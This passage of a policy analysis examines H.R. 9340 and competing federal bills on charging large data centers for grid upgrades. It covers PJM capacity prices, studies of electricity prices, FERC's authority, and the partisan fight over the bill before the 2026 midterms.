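Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for projects that had not yet been built but might open by the middle of 2027, Utility Dive reported. If many of them never open, customers will have paid extra to serve demand that never appeared. This resembles a stranded cost, but the deposit under H.R. 9340 would not cover it because it secures only the cost of upgrades.

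Forecasting mistakes are likely. A commentary in RTO Insider, a trade publication, called data center demand "extraordinarily difficult to forecast" and warned that most current connection requests may come to nothing. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, November 19, 2026) reported that state consumer advocates and the monitor wanted PJM to delay the December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

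A state that adopted the bill's standard could not undo these charges. The four auctions have fixed the price through May 2029, and the monitor describes the effect of the earlier ones as "irreversible." States also cannot change the auctions. Monitoring Analytics (2026) cited a 2016 Supreme Court decision, *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, for the rule that federal authority over capacity auctions overrides state actions that interfere with them. A commission could still assign more of a utility's capacity costs to data centers, but that is not part of the standard.

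### Data centers or bad market rules?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry and the power grid, disputes the monitor's explanation. It agrees that the capacity auction caused most of a 15 percent increase in PJM households' bills. But it blames the design of the auction, which sets the price using PJM's own forecasts of supply and demand, and concludes that "the fault is government policy, not AI."

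The firm later quantified part of this by spending six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

The two explanations can both be right, because data centers and a faulty model can make each other's effects worse. Suppose the price is $300 with both, $100 without the data centers, $150 without the model's errors and $80 without either. Removing the data centers would save $200 and removing the errors would save $150. Those savings add up to $350, but the total increase is only $220. The monitor's 46 percent is therefore an estimate of what would have happened without data centers, and the other 54 percent can't be read as the share caused by everything else.

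Another limit of the monitor's method is that it takes the supply of power plants as given. If data centers had never come and prices had stayed low, some owners might have closed old plants, which would have raised prices somewhat anyway. The monitor also has a policy position, that PJM should buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction. Still, PJM itself attributes the shortage to demand growing faster than supply, and its forecasts show that data centers are a large part of that growth.

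So far, the high prices have attracted few new plants. In the July auction, PJM bought 525 megawatts from new plants and expansions, less than half of one percent of the total. New Jersey's investigation found that investors were holding back because they could not predict how much data center demand would appear or how PJM would change its rules.

### Why prices fell in states where demand grew

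The best-known evidence on the other side is a comparison of state electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. Prices fell, after adjusting for inflation, in the states where demand grew fastest, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. A regression that tried to separate the effect of growing demand from other differences between states supported the same conclusion, according to the American Public Power Association.

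The likely reason is the one in the $60 million case. Many utilities had spare capacity after years of flat demand.

The study measured growth in electricity demand of every kind, though news reports sometimes present its result as a finding about data centers. Its evidence could include states where new factories and new residents used up spare capacity.

The study also measured the average price across all customers, and data centers can lower that average without saving anyone money. If a state sells half its power to households at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and half to businesses at 14 cents, the average is 16 cents. If data centers then increase total sales by a fifth and pay 10 cents, the average drops to 15 cents, although every existing customer pays the same as before.

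The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Companies that use a lot of electricity prefer to build where it's cheap and likely to stay cheap, so some of the pattern may reflect low prices attracting demand. A regression comparing states can reduce this problem but can't easily remove it.

Despite these doubts, the result is good evidence against the claim that growth in demand must raise prices. It is weaker evidence about households, and even weaker about the years after 2024, because PJM's high capacity prices took effect only in June 2025.

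The researchers have since extended their data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), an update from July, covers prices through 2025. Utility Dive (2026) reported its main numbers:

- The average price rose 2.6 percent between 2024 and 2025 after inflation.
- That left it only 3 percent higher than in 2019, again after inflation.
- Before adjusting for inflation, residential prices had risen 33 percent since 2019, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones.

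General inflation therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in the six-year average. Brattle's Hledik (2026) made the same point about earlier data in *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*. But the average doesn't show that households did worse than businesses, and the dispute over H.R. 9340 is about that difference.

### Hidden discounts and Virginia's forecast

A gap between household and business prices could arise without utilities shifting costs from one group to the other. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Martin and Peskoe, two lawyers from Harvard Law School, examines how utilities compete to attract technology companies and how they can recover the cost of discounts from other customers. The paper draws on about 40 state regulatory proceedings, according to Latitude Media.

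Utility Dive reported that the paper identified at least three ways consumers can end up paying data center costs. One is a special contract between a utility and a data center, which a commission may approve with little public scrutiny. If the contract price is too low, the utility can ask to recover the shortfall in its next general rate case. Another is the sharing of transmission costs under federal rules that state commissions do not control. The third occurs when data centers connect directly to an existing power plant and avoid some of the grid charges that other customers pay.

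The bill's standard would work best on special contracts, because it applies to a rate "charged, or entered into," by a utility. A contract would have to recover the full cost of the upgrades. The commission would still need to check the utility's numbers, and Martin and Peskoe argue that "the subjectivity and complexity of ratemaking" make cost shifts hard to see. Their paper is good evidence that utilities have the motive and means to shift costs, but it does not measure how much households have paid.

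Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so its legislature asked its audit agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, to study them. The commission's December 2024 report, *Data Centers in Virginia*, used modeling by the consultancy E3 and found that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates then in force. But it estimated that by 2040, growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission costs.

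The two findings are consistent because a data center can pay its proper share by the usual methods and still raise other customers' bills. In the $300 million case, everyone paid the same rate and each household still lost $82. The Virginia study is therefore some of the best evidence for the bill's approach, because charging data centers the full incremental cost would prevent at least part of such an increase. But the study's estimate depends on a forecast of demand sixteen years ahead, and Virginia has since approved a new rate class for large users.

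The studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Berkeley Lab's original study ended in 2024, when many utilities still had spare capacity, while the Virginia forecast describes a future in which they have to build more. The studies also measure different things. The PJM monitor measured a regional price that responds quickly to expected demand, so a data center can raise that price years before it opens. An increase that was limited to one region and had only just begun would barely change a national average of retail prices.

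### Fuel, old equipment and storms

Data centers are only one reason bills have risen. In 2025, the average price of energy in PJM's wholesale market rose by about half, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour. The monitor attributed 58.5 percent of the increase to fuel and other materials that power plants use up. Gas and coal had both become more expensive.

The first half of 2026 was more expensive still. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, compared with $76.16 a year earlier.

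| Part of the wholesale cost | Increase per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Energy | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $1.06 |
| Everything else | $0.59 |
| Total | $38.34 |

The monitor estimates that data centers added $11.11 to the 2026 price through the capacity market. That is at most 29 percent of the year's increase, because prices in June 2025 already included some of the effect.

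Energy accounted for more than 60 percent of the increase. A large part of that came in January, when energy prices averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 in March. Data centers use similar amounts of power in both months, so they can't be the main reason for the difference. They may still have widened it, because each extra megawatt of demand raises prices more when the grid is short of power. They also increase demand for gas. The monitor's estimate of $11.11 doesn't include either effect.

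These figures exclude the local network of poles, wires and transformers, which is the source of many other increases in bills. Utilities are replacing equipment at the end of its life, and the new equipment costs more than the old did. After a hurricane or wildfire, a utility may also charge its customers for repairs over several years, and then for stronger lines. Households pay most of these costs because the largest customers make little use of the local network. This is probably part of the reason residential prices have risen faster than business prices since 2019.

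The bill would do nothing about the costs of fuel, aging equipment or storms, and it isn't meant to. More importantly, it could have prevented little of PJM's recent increase. Transmission is the only item in the table that the standard would clearly cover, and it accounts for less than 3 percent of the total. That share will probably grow as utilities finish the lines they are now planning for data centers, since customers don't start paying for most lines until the lines are in service.

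The bill could protect households more in states such as Georgia, where the commission can charge a data center for its utility's new plants. In New Jersey, households buy their power through the regional market, so most of the cost increase would reach them even if the state adopted the bill in full.

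## Whether a binding federal rule would do better

States could decline to adopt H.R. 9340's standard, and those that adopted it could still do little about costs that reach households through regional markets. Heinrich proposes acting instead through FERC, which regulates those markets and can issue orders that utilities must obey.

But some of the bills that look stricter than H.R. 9340 are also partly or wholly optional, and most of the binding ones cover a narrower set of costs.

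### The rival bills

The SHIELD Act, Castor's earlier bill with Levin, would put customers above 75 megawatts in a separate rate class. That class would pay for upgrades even if a customer used less power than forecast, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 7066*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. H.R. 9340 covers that case less clearly. The SHIELD Act would also require states to explain their decisions to Congress, but it is another must-consider standard, so a state could decline it too. Its 13 cosponsors are all Democrats and include Greg Landsman of Ohio, who has a rival bill, H.R. 8033.

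Tonko leads the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, leads the Senate version. Castor cosponsored it in April, two months before introducing H.R. 9340. The *Power for the People Act* would make grid operators set up a separate waiting list for data centers above 50 megawatts, and no new data center could connect without going through that list. For retail rates, however, it has a must-consider standard with the same deadlines and exemptions as H.R. 9340. Unlike H.R. 9340, it offers state commissions grants and technical help.

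Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the strictest rule on transmission costs. His *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make a customer above 50 megawatts pay for every transmission upgrade it required, with no refund. The customer would also have to arrange new generation to match its needs and agree to cut its electricity use when the grid operator asked.

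The GRID Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would instead require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid, according to a summary described in Axios' *Hawley circulating data center costs bill*. The bill would also guarantee that data centers do not raise consumers' utility prices.

| Bill | Who must act | Customers covered | What they pay for | If they do not comply | Status |
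|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9340 | State commissions, which may decline | 100 megawatts or more | Upgrades to power plants, transmission and local lines | Nothing, unless the state adopts the standard | Passed the House |
| SHIELD Act (H.R. 7066) | State commissions, which may decline | Above 75 megawatts | The same upgrades, even if they use less power than forecast | Nothing, unless the state adopts the standard | Sent to committee in January |
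| Power for the People Act (H.R. 8241) | FERC, plus state commissions, which may decline the part on retail rates | Above 50 megawatts | Local transmission upgrades and a share of the existing grid | No connection | Introduced in April |
| Schiff's bill (S. 4559) | FERC | Above 50 megawatts | All transmission upgrades they require, plus new power supply | No connection | Introduced in May |
| Heinrich's GRID Savings Act (S. 5199) | FERC | 150 megawatts or more | Their own connection, plus an advance for shared upgrades | FERC's existing penalties | Introduced in August |
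| Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act | Data centers | New data centers, with no size given in Axios' account | Their own power supply | No penalty given in Axios' account | Proposed in the Senate |

### How Heinrich's bill would work

Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act on August 3, according to Nober's *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*. The *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give FERC authority over connections between very large customers and the interstate transmission system, and one year to write rules for them. The bill would cover factories as well as data centers, although Latitude Media pointed out that its 150-megawatt threshold leaves out many other large users.

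The definition handles some difficult cases better than H.R. 9340 does. It combines neighboring sites owned by affiliated companies, and it ignores on-site power plants when measuring a customer's size. But it counts only demand behind a single connection to the grid, so a campus with two 100-megawatt connections might not be covered.

The bill would require a data center to pay the full cost of any equipment that serves only that data center, such as the line connecting it to the grid. The data center would also pay for upgrades to the shared network, but it would get that money back as credits against its transmission charges.

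Suppose a data center needs a $50 million connection and $200 million of upgrades to the shared network. It pays for the connection and doesn't get that money back. It also advances the $200 million, but gets it back as credits against its transmission charges. If those charges are $20 million a year, the credits cover them for ten years, ignoring interest. The utility then recovers the $200 million from all its transmission customers, including the utilities that serve households.

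The advance still protects other customers from a stranded cost. If the data center closed after four years, it would have recovered only $80 million of the advance, and FERC could let the utility keep the rest. The bill also requires financial security in case a project "fails to proceed or perform." But for a data center that stays open, this protection is weaker than H.R. 9340's "full, incremental cost" requirement.

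Heinrich modeled the rule on the one for new power plants. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's one-page summary, *GRID Savings Act*, says the biggest electricity users would follow "the same basic rules" that power plants have followed for two decades. Those rules give credits partly because a stronger network benefits everyone, an argument that is weaker for data centers because they add demand rather than supply. The bill lets FERC adapt the rules for large customers, so it could choose a stricter version. FERC has already allowed PJM and some other grid operators to charge new power plants for network upgrades without repaying them.

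The bill would also let a large customer, such as a data center, volunteer to fund part of a major transmission line that a region had already chosen to build. In return, the customer would receive a right to transmission service that the line made possible. If a data center put $300 million toward a $1 billion line, the region's other customers would share the remaining $700 million. FERC would decide how much service the data center got, and for how long.

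A company that needs power around the clock might pay a lot to be sure of getting it. Heinrich told E&E News that developers "need to be bringing capital to the table." Under the bill, the money must not affect which lines a region selects, so a company could not use it to get a line that planners had rejected. Households would pay less for the line but might have less of its capacity to use.

FERC would enforce these requirements mainly through tariffs, the binding rulebooks that transmission owners file with it. A utility could not lawfully connect a large customer on other terms. The bill creates no new fine, but it puts the rule in a part of the Federal Power Act that already allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation. The payments and security should matter more than the penalties, because FERC can require them before the data center gets any power.

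The bill does not charge anyone for power plants. Heinrich also told the Senate in September that Congress should make developers conserve water and use clean energy, Roll Call reported, but the GRID Savings Act requires neither.

### The rule that Congress approved

Heinrich had more success with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. He negotiated it with Republican Senators Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The Senate passed it 62-33, and Congress had sent it to President Trump by December 2, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026).

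News reports describe its data center rule as covering both electricity and grid upgrades, but Heinrich's description is narrower. The fact sheet in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver* says data centers would have to pay "all of their associated transmission costs."

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, from the consultancy Grid Strategies (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports that under the bill, utilities would charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce other customers' charges. The bill also has a "Ratepayer Protection Floor," a set of further protections that states could choose to adopt. The binding part therefore seems to be mostly about transmission, while states would still decide whether utilities charge data centers for new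 power plants.

Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office said the estimate covers ten years, Edwards reported. The additional $3.5 billion a year would save an average home about $10 a year if it were spread evenly over all the electricity that other customers buy. The savings would be larger in regions where utilities are building many lines for data centers. By comparison, data centers' effect on the capacity market costs an average home in PJM roughly $115 a year.

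Cha and Kircher (2026) took a harsher view in a memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*. They warned that the bill would speed up data center construction with "little or no affordability benefit." If regulators pass the money on, the estimated $10 a year would be a small benefit, but not zero.

Other objections concern the rest of the nearly 500-page bill. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* that some Democrats opposed the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought no better deal was possible with a Republican president.

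### What Congress can order

Congress could not make H.R. 9340 binding just by changing "consider" to "adopt." The Supreme Court upheld PURPA in 1982 because states remained free to refuse its standards, and later decisions bar Congress from ordering states to regulate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which struck down a federal law barring states from legalizing sports betting, the Court said that a federal law can override state law only if it regulates private parties.

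Congress could aim the rule at companies instead. For example, it could forbid utilities from selling power to a new 100-megawatt data center for less than the incremental cost of serving it, or charge the data center directly. Congress's power over interstate commerce allows this, and a state commission could not lawfully approve a lower rate.

If Congress could order a state commission to adopt an unpopular rate, the commission would have to enforce it, and voters might blame the commissioners for Congress's decision. When Congress regulates the utility itself, a federal agency has to enforce the rule and Congress takes the blame.

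Congress could also pressure states without ordering them to act. It could give grid funding only to states that adopted the standard, or let FERC set data center rates in states that declined it. The Supreme Court has accepted both methods in principle, within limits.

The Federal Power Act, not the Constitution, bars federal regulation of retail rates, but FERC cannot lift that ban by itself. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court let FERC set payments for customers who reduce their electricity use, because the payments were part of the wholesale market. The Court also made clear that FERC may not set retail rates, even though its wholesale rules affect them.

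Congress could amend the act, but the bills from Heinrich, Schiff and Tonko all leave retail rates with the states. This makes practical sense, because FERC would otherwise have to decide how much of a Georgia gas plant each data center had made necessary, and then do the same for utilities across the country.

These bills regulate the data center's connection to the transmission grid instead. It is disputed whether current law already gives FERC that power. Passing Heinrich's bill would settle that question, since Congress can decide how far FERC's authority extends, though Latitude Media wrote that the bill would "reopen those sticky jurisdictional questions." Courts might still have to decide which connections it covers. A data center that joined the grid through a local distribution line could argue that Heinrich's rule did not apply to it, while the Power for the People Act covers both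 transmission and distribution connections.

### What FERC is doing without a new law

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that the connections of large customers to interstate transmission were already "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction." He used Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act to propose that FERC write a rule for them. That section resembles a must-consider standard, because the secretary can require FERC to consider a proposal but not to adopt it. Heinrich and Lee supported the proposal, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee Back DOE Proposal Requiring FERC Action on Large-Load Grid Connections* (2025).

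Some utilities also wanted FERC to act. FirstEnergy, which owns power lines in Ohio, Pennsylvania and other states, asked FERC to make data centers pay the transmission costs of connecting them, according to *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* (Howland, June 9, 2026). The company based its proposal on FERC's approach to gas pipelines. When a pipeline expands, FERC generally expects the customers who need the expansion to pay for it if sharing the cost would raise other customers' rates.

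FERC's unanimous June 2026 orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates did less than Wright had proposed. FERC agreed that current tariffs had not kept up with data centers, but it only told the operators to justify or change them. Latitude Media thought this would probably be much faster than writing a national rule.

Five of the operators have since filed major changes to their tariffs, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, November 19, 2026). FERC can accept, reject or modify the proposals. Judging by the title, the plans differ, so a household's protection may depend on its region.

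The June orders do not cover utilities outside the regional markets, including Southern Company and most others in the Southeast. A federal statute could cover them. New commissioners could also change FERC's orders, whereas undoing a statute would require Congress to repeal it.

### Which of the missing costs a federal rule would reach

A federal rule has the clearest advantage with transmission lines that several states share, because FERC can change how a region divides the cost and a single state's commission cannot. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and Schiff's bill would probably both apply to at least some of these costs. Heinrich's earlier bill would not change how a region divides them, except through voluntary contributions. The Power for the People Act would assign data centers only the cost of local transmission upgrades.

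The Power for the People Act says that a data center must pay for both its local transmission upgrades and its share of the existing grid. H.R. 9340 leaves open whether data centers must pay for both, though they would under its generous reading, in which households gain when a data center connects.

Higher capacity prices are a much larger cost in PJM, and Schiff's bill does the most to limit them. If a 1,000-megawatt data center had to bring 1,000 megawatts of new supply, supply would rise with demand and the auction price should change much less. The bill would also bar an existing power plant from diverting its output to a data center if that left other customers short, unless new generation replaced the diverted power.

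Schiff's bill also deals with demand that may never appear. Grid operators would have to produce at least one forecast that counted only customers who had shown commitment, for example with a signed contract or collateral. That could reduce the problem in PJM, where customers are paying for capacity to serve data centers that no one has built. But the bill doesn't require PJM to use this forecast in its capacity auction.

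Under the Power for the People Act, a grid operator could delay or refuse a data center that was likely to make capacity less affordable for everyone else. Data centers that brought their own low-carbon or carbon-free supply would go first. The rule could be powerful protection, but the operator would have to decide how large a price increase was too much. Heinrich's GRID Savings Act and the SHIELD Act have no comparable rule on capacity prices.

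None of the bills would directly charge data centers for raising the price of gas. The SHIELD Act and the Power for the People Act would limit the problem by giving priority to data centers with clean power. Hawley's bill could make it worse, because a data center that needs its own reliable supply will often choose gas.

Most of the bills also do little about data centers that already have contracts. Heinrich's covers new or expanded demand, and Schiff's tells FERC to avoid disrupting projects that are well underway. Hawley's bill may be the exception, since its summary calls for a "10-year off-ramp" for data centers to find other power. That could create large stranded costs. If a utility built a thirty-year power plant for a data center that had to leave the grid after ten years, someone would have to pay for the other twenty. Keeping the promise to protect consumers' prices would require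 an exit fee or some other source of money.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have instead proposed a moratorium on new data centers. Pallone has also called for a nationwide moratorium, and PYMNTS reported that his call overshadowed a committee vote on H.R. 9340. A moratorium would prevent new projects from raising prices by any route, including fuel and regional capacity. It would not lower the capacity prices that PJM has already fixed through May 2029, and it would block data centers that could reduce household bills by using spare capacity. Supporters also want it for reasons that have little to do with rates. On electricity bills alone, it is hard to justify stopping every project when a rule could charge for the expensive ones.

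### Objections to a binding rule

The deadlines proposed for a federal rule are no longer than those in H.R. 9340. Heinrich and Schiff would give FERC one year to write the rule, and Schiff would give transmission providers another 180 days to file their changes. H.R. 9340 would give states two years just to decide. Opponents can still argue that a federal rule would take too long, because FERC would need time to write it, utilities would have to revise their tariffs, and companies or states would probably sue. Lawsuits do not always suspend a rule, however. FERC's 2011 rule on transmission planning stayed in force while a court considered challenges to it, and the court upheld it in 2014.

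A more serious objection is that high connection costs could drive data centers off the grid. A company facing a large bill for upgrades might build its own gas plant, which would add to local pollution and to demand for gas. The company would also pay nothing toward the existing grid, so households would lose any saving from sharing that cost.

Leaving the grid is expensive. A data center that builds its own power plant still needs backup, which the grid usually provides more cheaply than a second plant would. Schiff's bill also stops companies that generate their own power from avoiding all charges if they still rely on the grid for backup. If connecting a data center would cost more than it could ever contribute, other customers may be better off without it. The risk that data centers will leave the grid is therefore a better argument against overcharging them than against charging them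 the full cost.

Binding rules could also push data centers, and their costs, into places with weaker rules. This already happens between states, which is one of the better arguments for a national rule. But Heinrich's bill exempts the main Texas grid, which has the largest group of proposed large customers in the country, according to Latitude Media. If the rule moved more projects to Texas, households there could face higher costs without the bill's protection. Some of the effect could reach other states through the price of gas.

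The hardest objection to dismiss is that states would lose control, because many have gone further than some of the federal bills. Latitude Media's research arm counted 18 states with a tariff specifically for data centers, half led by Democratic governors and half by Republicans. The median tariff starts at 50 megawatts and none starts above 100, while Heinrich's rule would start at 150.

A high federal threshold does no harm if states can still regulate the customers below it and add their own charges for those above it. Schiff's bill provides that its transmission charges would not override state authority over retail rates, but Heinrich's has no such clause. If a state wanted a 200-megawatt data center to pay for network upgrades without reimbursement, but FERC's tariff entitled the data center to get the money back through credits, the federal rule would probably prevail. The state could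 try to recover the credited amount through retail rates, but the data center could argue in court that this was an attempt to undo a federal decision.

Congress could avoid the conflict by setting a federal minimum and explicitly allowing states to charge more. Each state would still decide who pays for its utilities' new power plants, which is the cost that H.R. 9340 addresses more broadly than Heinrich's bill does.

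## The votes in Congress and the charge that the bill was made for the election

H.R. 9340 passed the House 417-3 and stalled in the Senate two weeks later, less than five weeks before the midterm elections. Democrats called the bill a campaign message for vulnerable Republicans. Republicans replied that Democrats had blocked it to deny them a success. Some evidence supports each accusation.

### From a spring draft to the House floor

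Work on the bill began well before the fall campaign. Castor and Levin introduced the SHIELD Act in January 2026, and the first discussion draft of the Ratepayer Protection Act is dated April 22. Evans and Castor introduced H.R. 9340 on June 18, and the House energy subcommittee took it up on June 24. Husted introduced the Senate companion on July 16, according to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026). On July 21, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 9340 by 52 votes to 0, after narrowing it to data centers.

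Latta asked House leaders that day to bring the bill to the floor "as soon as possible," but the vote came eight weeks later. The committee's leaders had pushed for a vote in September, before members left for the last stretch of the campaign, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Guthrie said a vote would acknowledge that many members had constituents worried about data centers and energy costs.

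CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026) reported that Republican leaders fast-tracked the bill. They used suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting instead of a simple majority. The House passed H.R. 9340 this way on September 16. The three no votes came from Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois.

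The procedure makes the margin harder to interpret. A Democrat who wanted a binding rule could not propose one on the floor and had to either accept the optional standard or vote against a bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act seven weeks before an election. Many of the 417 who voted for it may have thought it was too weak but still preferred it to nothing. House Democrats did have enough votes to defeat the bill, since 141 votes against would have been enough with 420 members voting, and Democrats held more than 200 seats.

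### Two attempts in the Senate

Thune had said the bill could clear the Senate before the elections. The Senate's schedule was full, so the bill would probably have needed unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Husted asked for it on September 17, the day after the House vote.

Heinrich, a Democrat, blocked the bill because its standard would be voluntary, and asked the Senate to pass his own binding bill instead. Within a few minutes, Moreno, a Republican, blocked that request and called Heinrich's actions "Democrat obstruction," Roll Call reported. Thune said afterward that any return to H.R. 9340 would depend on how quickly the Senate finished other business, including a possible deal on energy permits.

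After one senator's objection, the next attempt put the whole Senate on record. Senate debate normally has no time limit, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end. Ending debate requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture. On September 30, Thune held a cloture vote on the motion to take up H.R. 9340, so senators were deciding whether to start work on the bill, not whether to pass it.

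The vote was 57-43. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party. They got four, from Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia.

If three more Democrats had voted yes, the party could have tried to amend the bill to make it binding. But an amended bill would have had to go back to the House, which had left in mid-September and canceled nearly two weeks of votes, according to ABC News. Neither chamber expected to meet in October, so only the version the House had already passed could realistically become law before the election. This partly supports Husted's claim that no other options remained, at least until November, although House Republican leaders had partly caused the problem by sending members home early.

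### Evidence that the election shaped the bill

All three of the bill's lead sponsors were in danger of losing their seats. In September, the newsletter Inside Elections rated Evans's and Husted's races as Toss-ups. It rated Castor's as Tilt Republican because Florida's legislature had redrawn her district. Roll Call ranked Husted the most vulnerable senator. The House bill had 35 Republican and seven Democratic cosponsors, and many of the Republicans were also in competitive races, including Jen Kiggans of Virginia, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania.

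Husted had a more specific reason to want the bill, because a law with his name attached would have given him an answer to attacks over data centers. As lieutenant governor, he had helped promote Ohio as a place to build them. His Democratic opponent, former Senator Sherrod Brown, ran ads calling him the "face of data centers." The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, warned in a memo that Husted could lose the seat over the issue.

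The timing of the Senate vote also suggests an electoral purpose. It was one of the last votes before the midterms, and Thune scheduled it alongside a bill to bar members of Congress from buying individual stocks. The stock ban was popular with candidates, but that bill also contained voter identification rules that Democrats called a poison pill. ABC News reported that Republicans wanted to portray Democrats as obstructing action on voters' main concerns. A party can benefit from such a vote even if it loses, because its candidates can campaign against the senators who voted no.

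Polls show why candidates of both parties wanted a measure on data centers that they could present to voters. The University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 people in late August, and 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their local community. Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats, 71 percent among independents and 52 percent among Republicans. The margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 is about 3 points, and it is larger for each party, so the poll doesn't settle whether most Republicans were opposed. But it suggests that Republican candidates could not count on their own voters to welcome data centers.

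That question was about having a data center nearby, which people may oppose because of noise or water use as well as electricity bills. Another national poll, which ABC News reported in September, was closer to the bill's subject. A majority of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about data centers' effect on electricity prices or water supplies in the communities where they are built. About six in ten supported limiting the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Neither result shows that voters wanted an optional standard for state regulators, and a limit on construction would go much further than H.R. 9340.

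### Evidence of other motives

The April draft is the best evidence that the bill was more than a campaign device. It already contained the must-consider standard more than six months before the election, and its main provisions on costs and guarantees remained nearly unchanged. The issue also predated the draft. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked FERC to act on large customers in October 2025, and state regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs that year.

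But April 2026 was in an election year, and voters were already paying more for electricity. An early draft makes it less likely that the bill was a last-minute stunt, but it doesn't show that its sponsors didn't have the election in mind.

The size of the House vote is weaker evidence than it looks against the accusation that the bill was made for the election. Most House members represent safe districts, so their own reelection can't explain why nearly all of them voted yes. But they could vote for it as a courtesy to colleagues in close races, and they had little reason not to. The bill cost the federal government almost nothing, imposed no charge on any company, and had the support of some of the technology companies it was about.

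The four Democratic senators are a better test, because they voted against their party's leaders and for a bill that could help a Republican. Ossoff was up for reelection in November and had an obvious reason to support a bill about electricity costs, but Hassan and Warnock were not up for reelection until 2028. Warnock and Ossoff represent Georgia, where electricity prices had risen sharply, so they may have thought a modest law was better than none.

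Allison Clements, who served on FERC from 2020 to 2024, told Roll Call that the bill was a useful bipartisan "expression of support" for what states and local governments were already doing, but that the change it would directly cause was "more limited." Her assessment leaves room for both motives, because expressing support is a normal purpose of both legislation and campaign messages.

The election probably explains the bill's timing and prominence better than its contents. Senate leaders seem unlikely to have held one of their last votes on an amendment to a 1978 utility law without a close race in Ohio. But the election alone doesn't explain why the standard was optional, since a vulnerable incumbent could have gained at least as much from a binding one. Republicans' preference for state control and the wish to keep industry support are more likely reasons. The optional standard partly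 fits The New Republic's suspicion that the bill mainly let incumbents look active, because it let them claim credit without antagonizing any utility or technology company.

### The charge that Democrats blocked the bill to hurt Republicans

Thune told the Senate on September 30 that it was hard to see any reason for the Democrats' opposition except "the desire to deny Republicans another win in an election year." His main evidence was the House vote, in which all but three of the Democrats who voted had supported the bill, including members who had publicly asked for something stricter. Two weeks later, 43 senators refused to begin debating it.

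The parties' interests changed between the two votes. In the House, a lead sponsor was Castor, a Democrat in a Republican-leaning district, so Democrats had a colleague to help. The lead sponsor in the Senate was Husted, whose race in Ohio could decide which party controlled the chamber. ABC News noted before the vote that Democratic senators knew passage "could give Husted's reelection prospects a lift." House Democrats had enough votes to defeat the bill under suspension of the rules if they had thought it was harmful.

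Senate Democratic Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said that making the rule optional "means zero." That criticism doesn't explain why Democrats had to stop the bill.

Schumer answered that Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim." Democrats had taken this position before the House vote, as Heinrich had introduced his binding bill six weeks earlier.

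Senate Democrats were also negotiating over another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It combined faster energy permits, which Republicans especially wanted, with binding rules for data centers. A photograph published with Blum's article shows Heinrich with two Republicans and another Democrat at a news conference on the bill on September 30, the day H.R. 9340 failed. Jane Flegal, a former Biden White House official, said in Harder (2026), *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, that "some teeth" on data centers were "just table stakes to getting a deal done." Passing an optional standard first could have weakened the Democrats' position in those talks.

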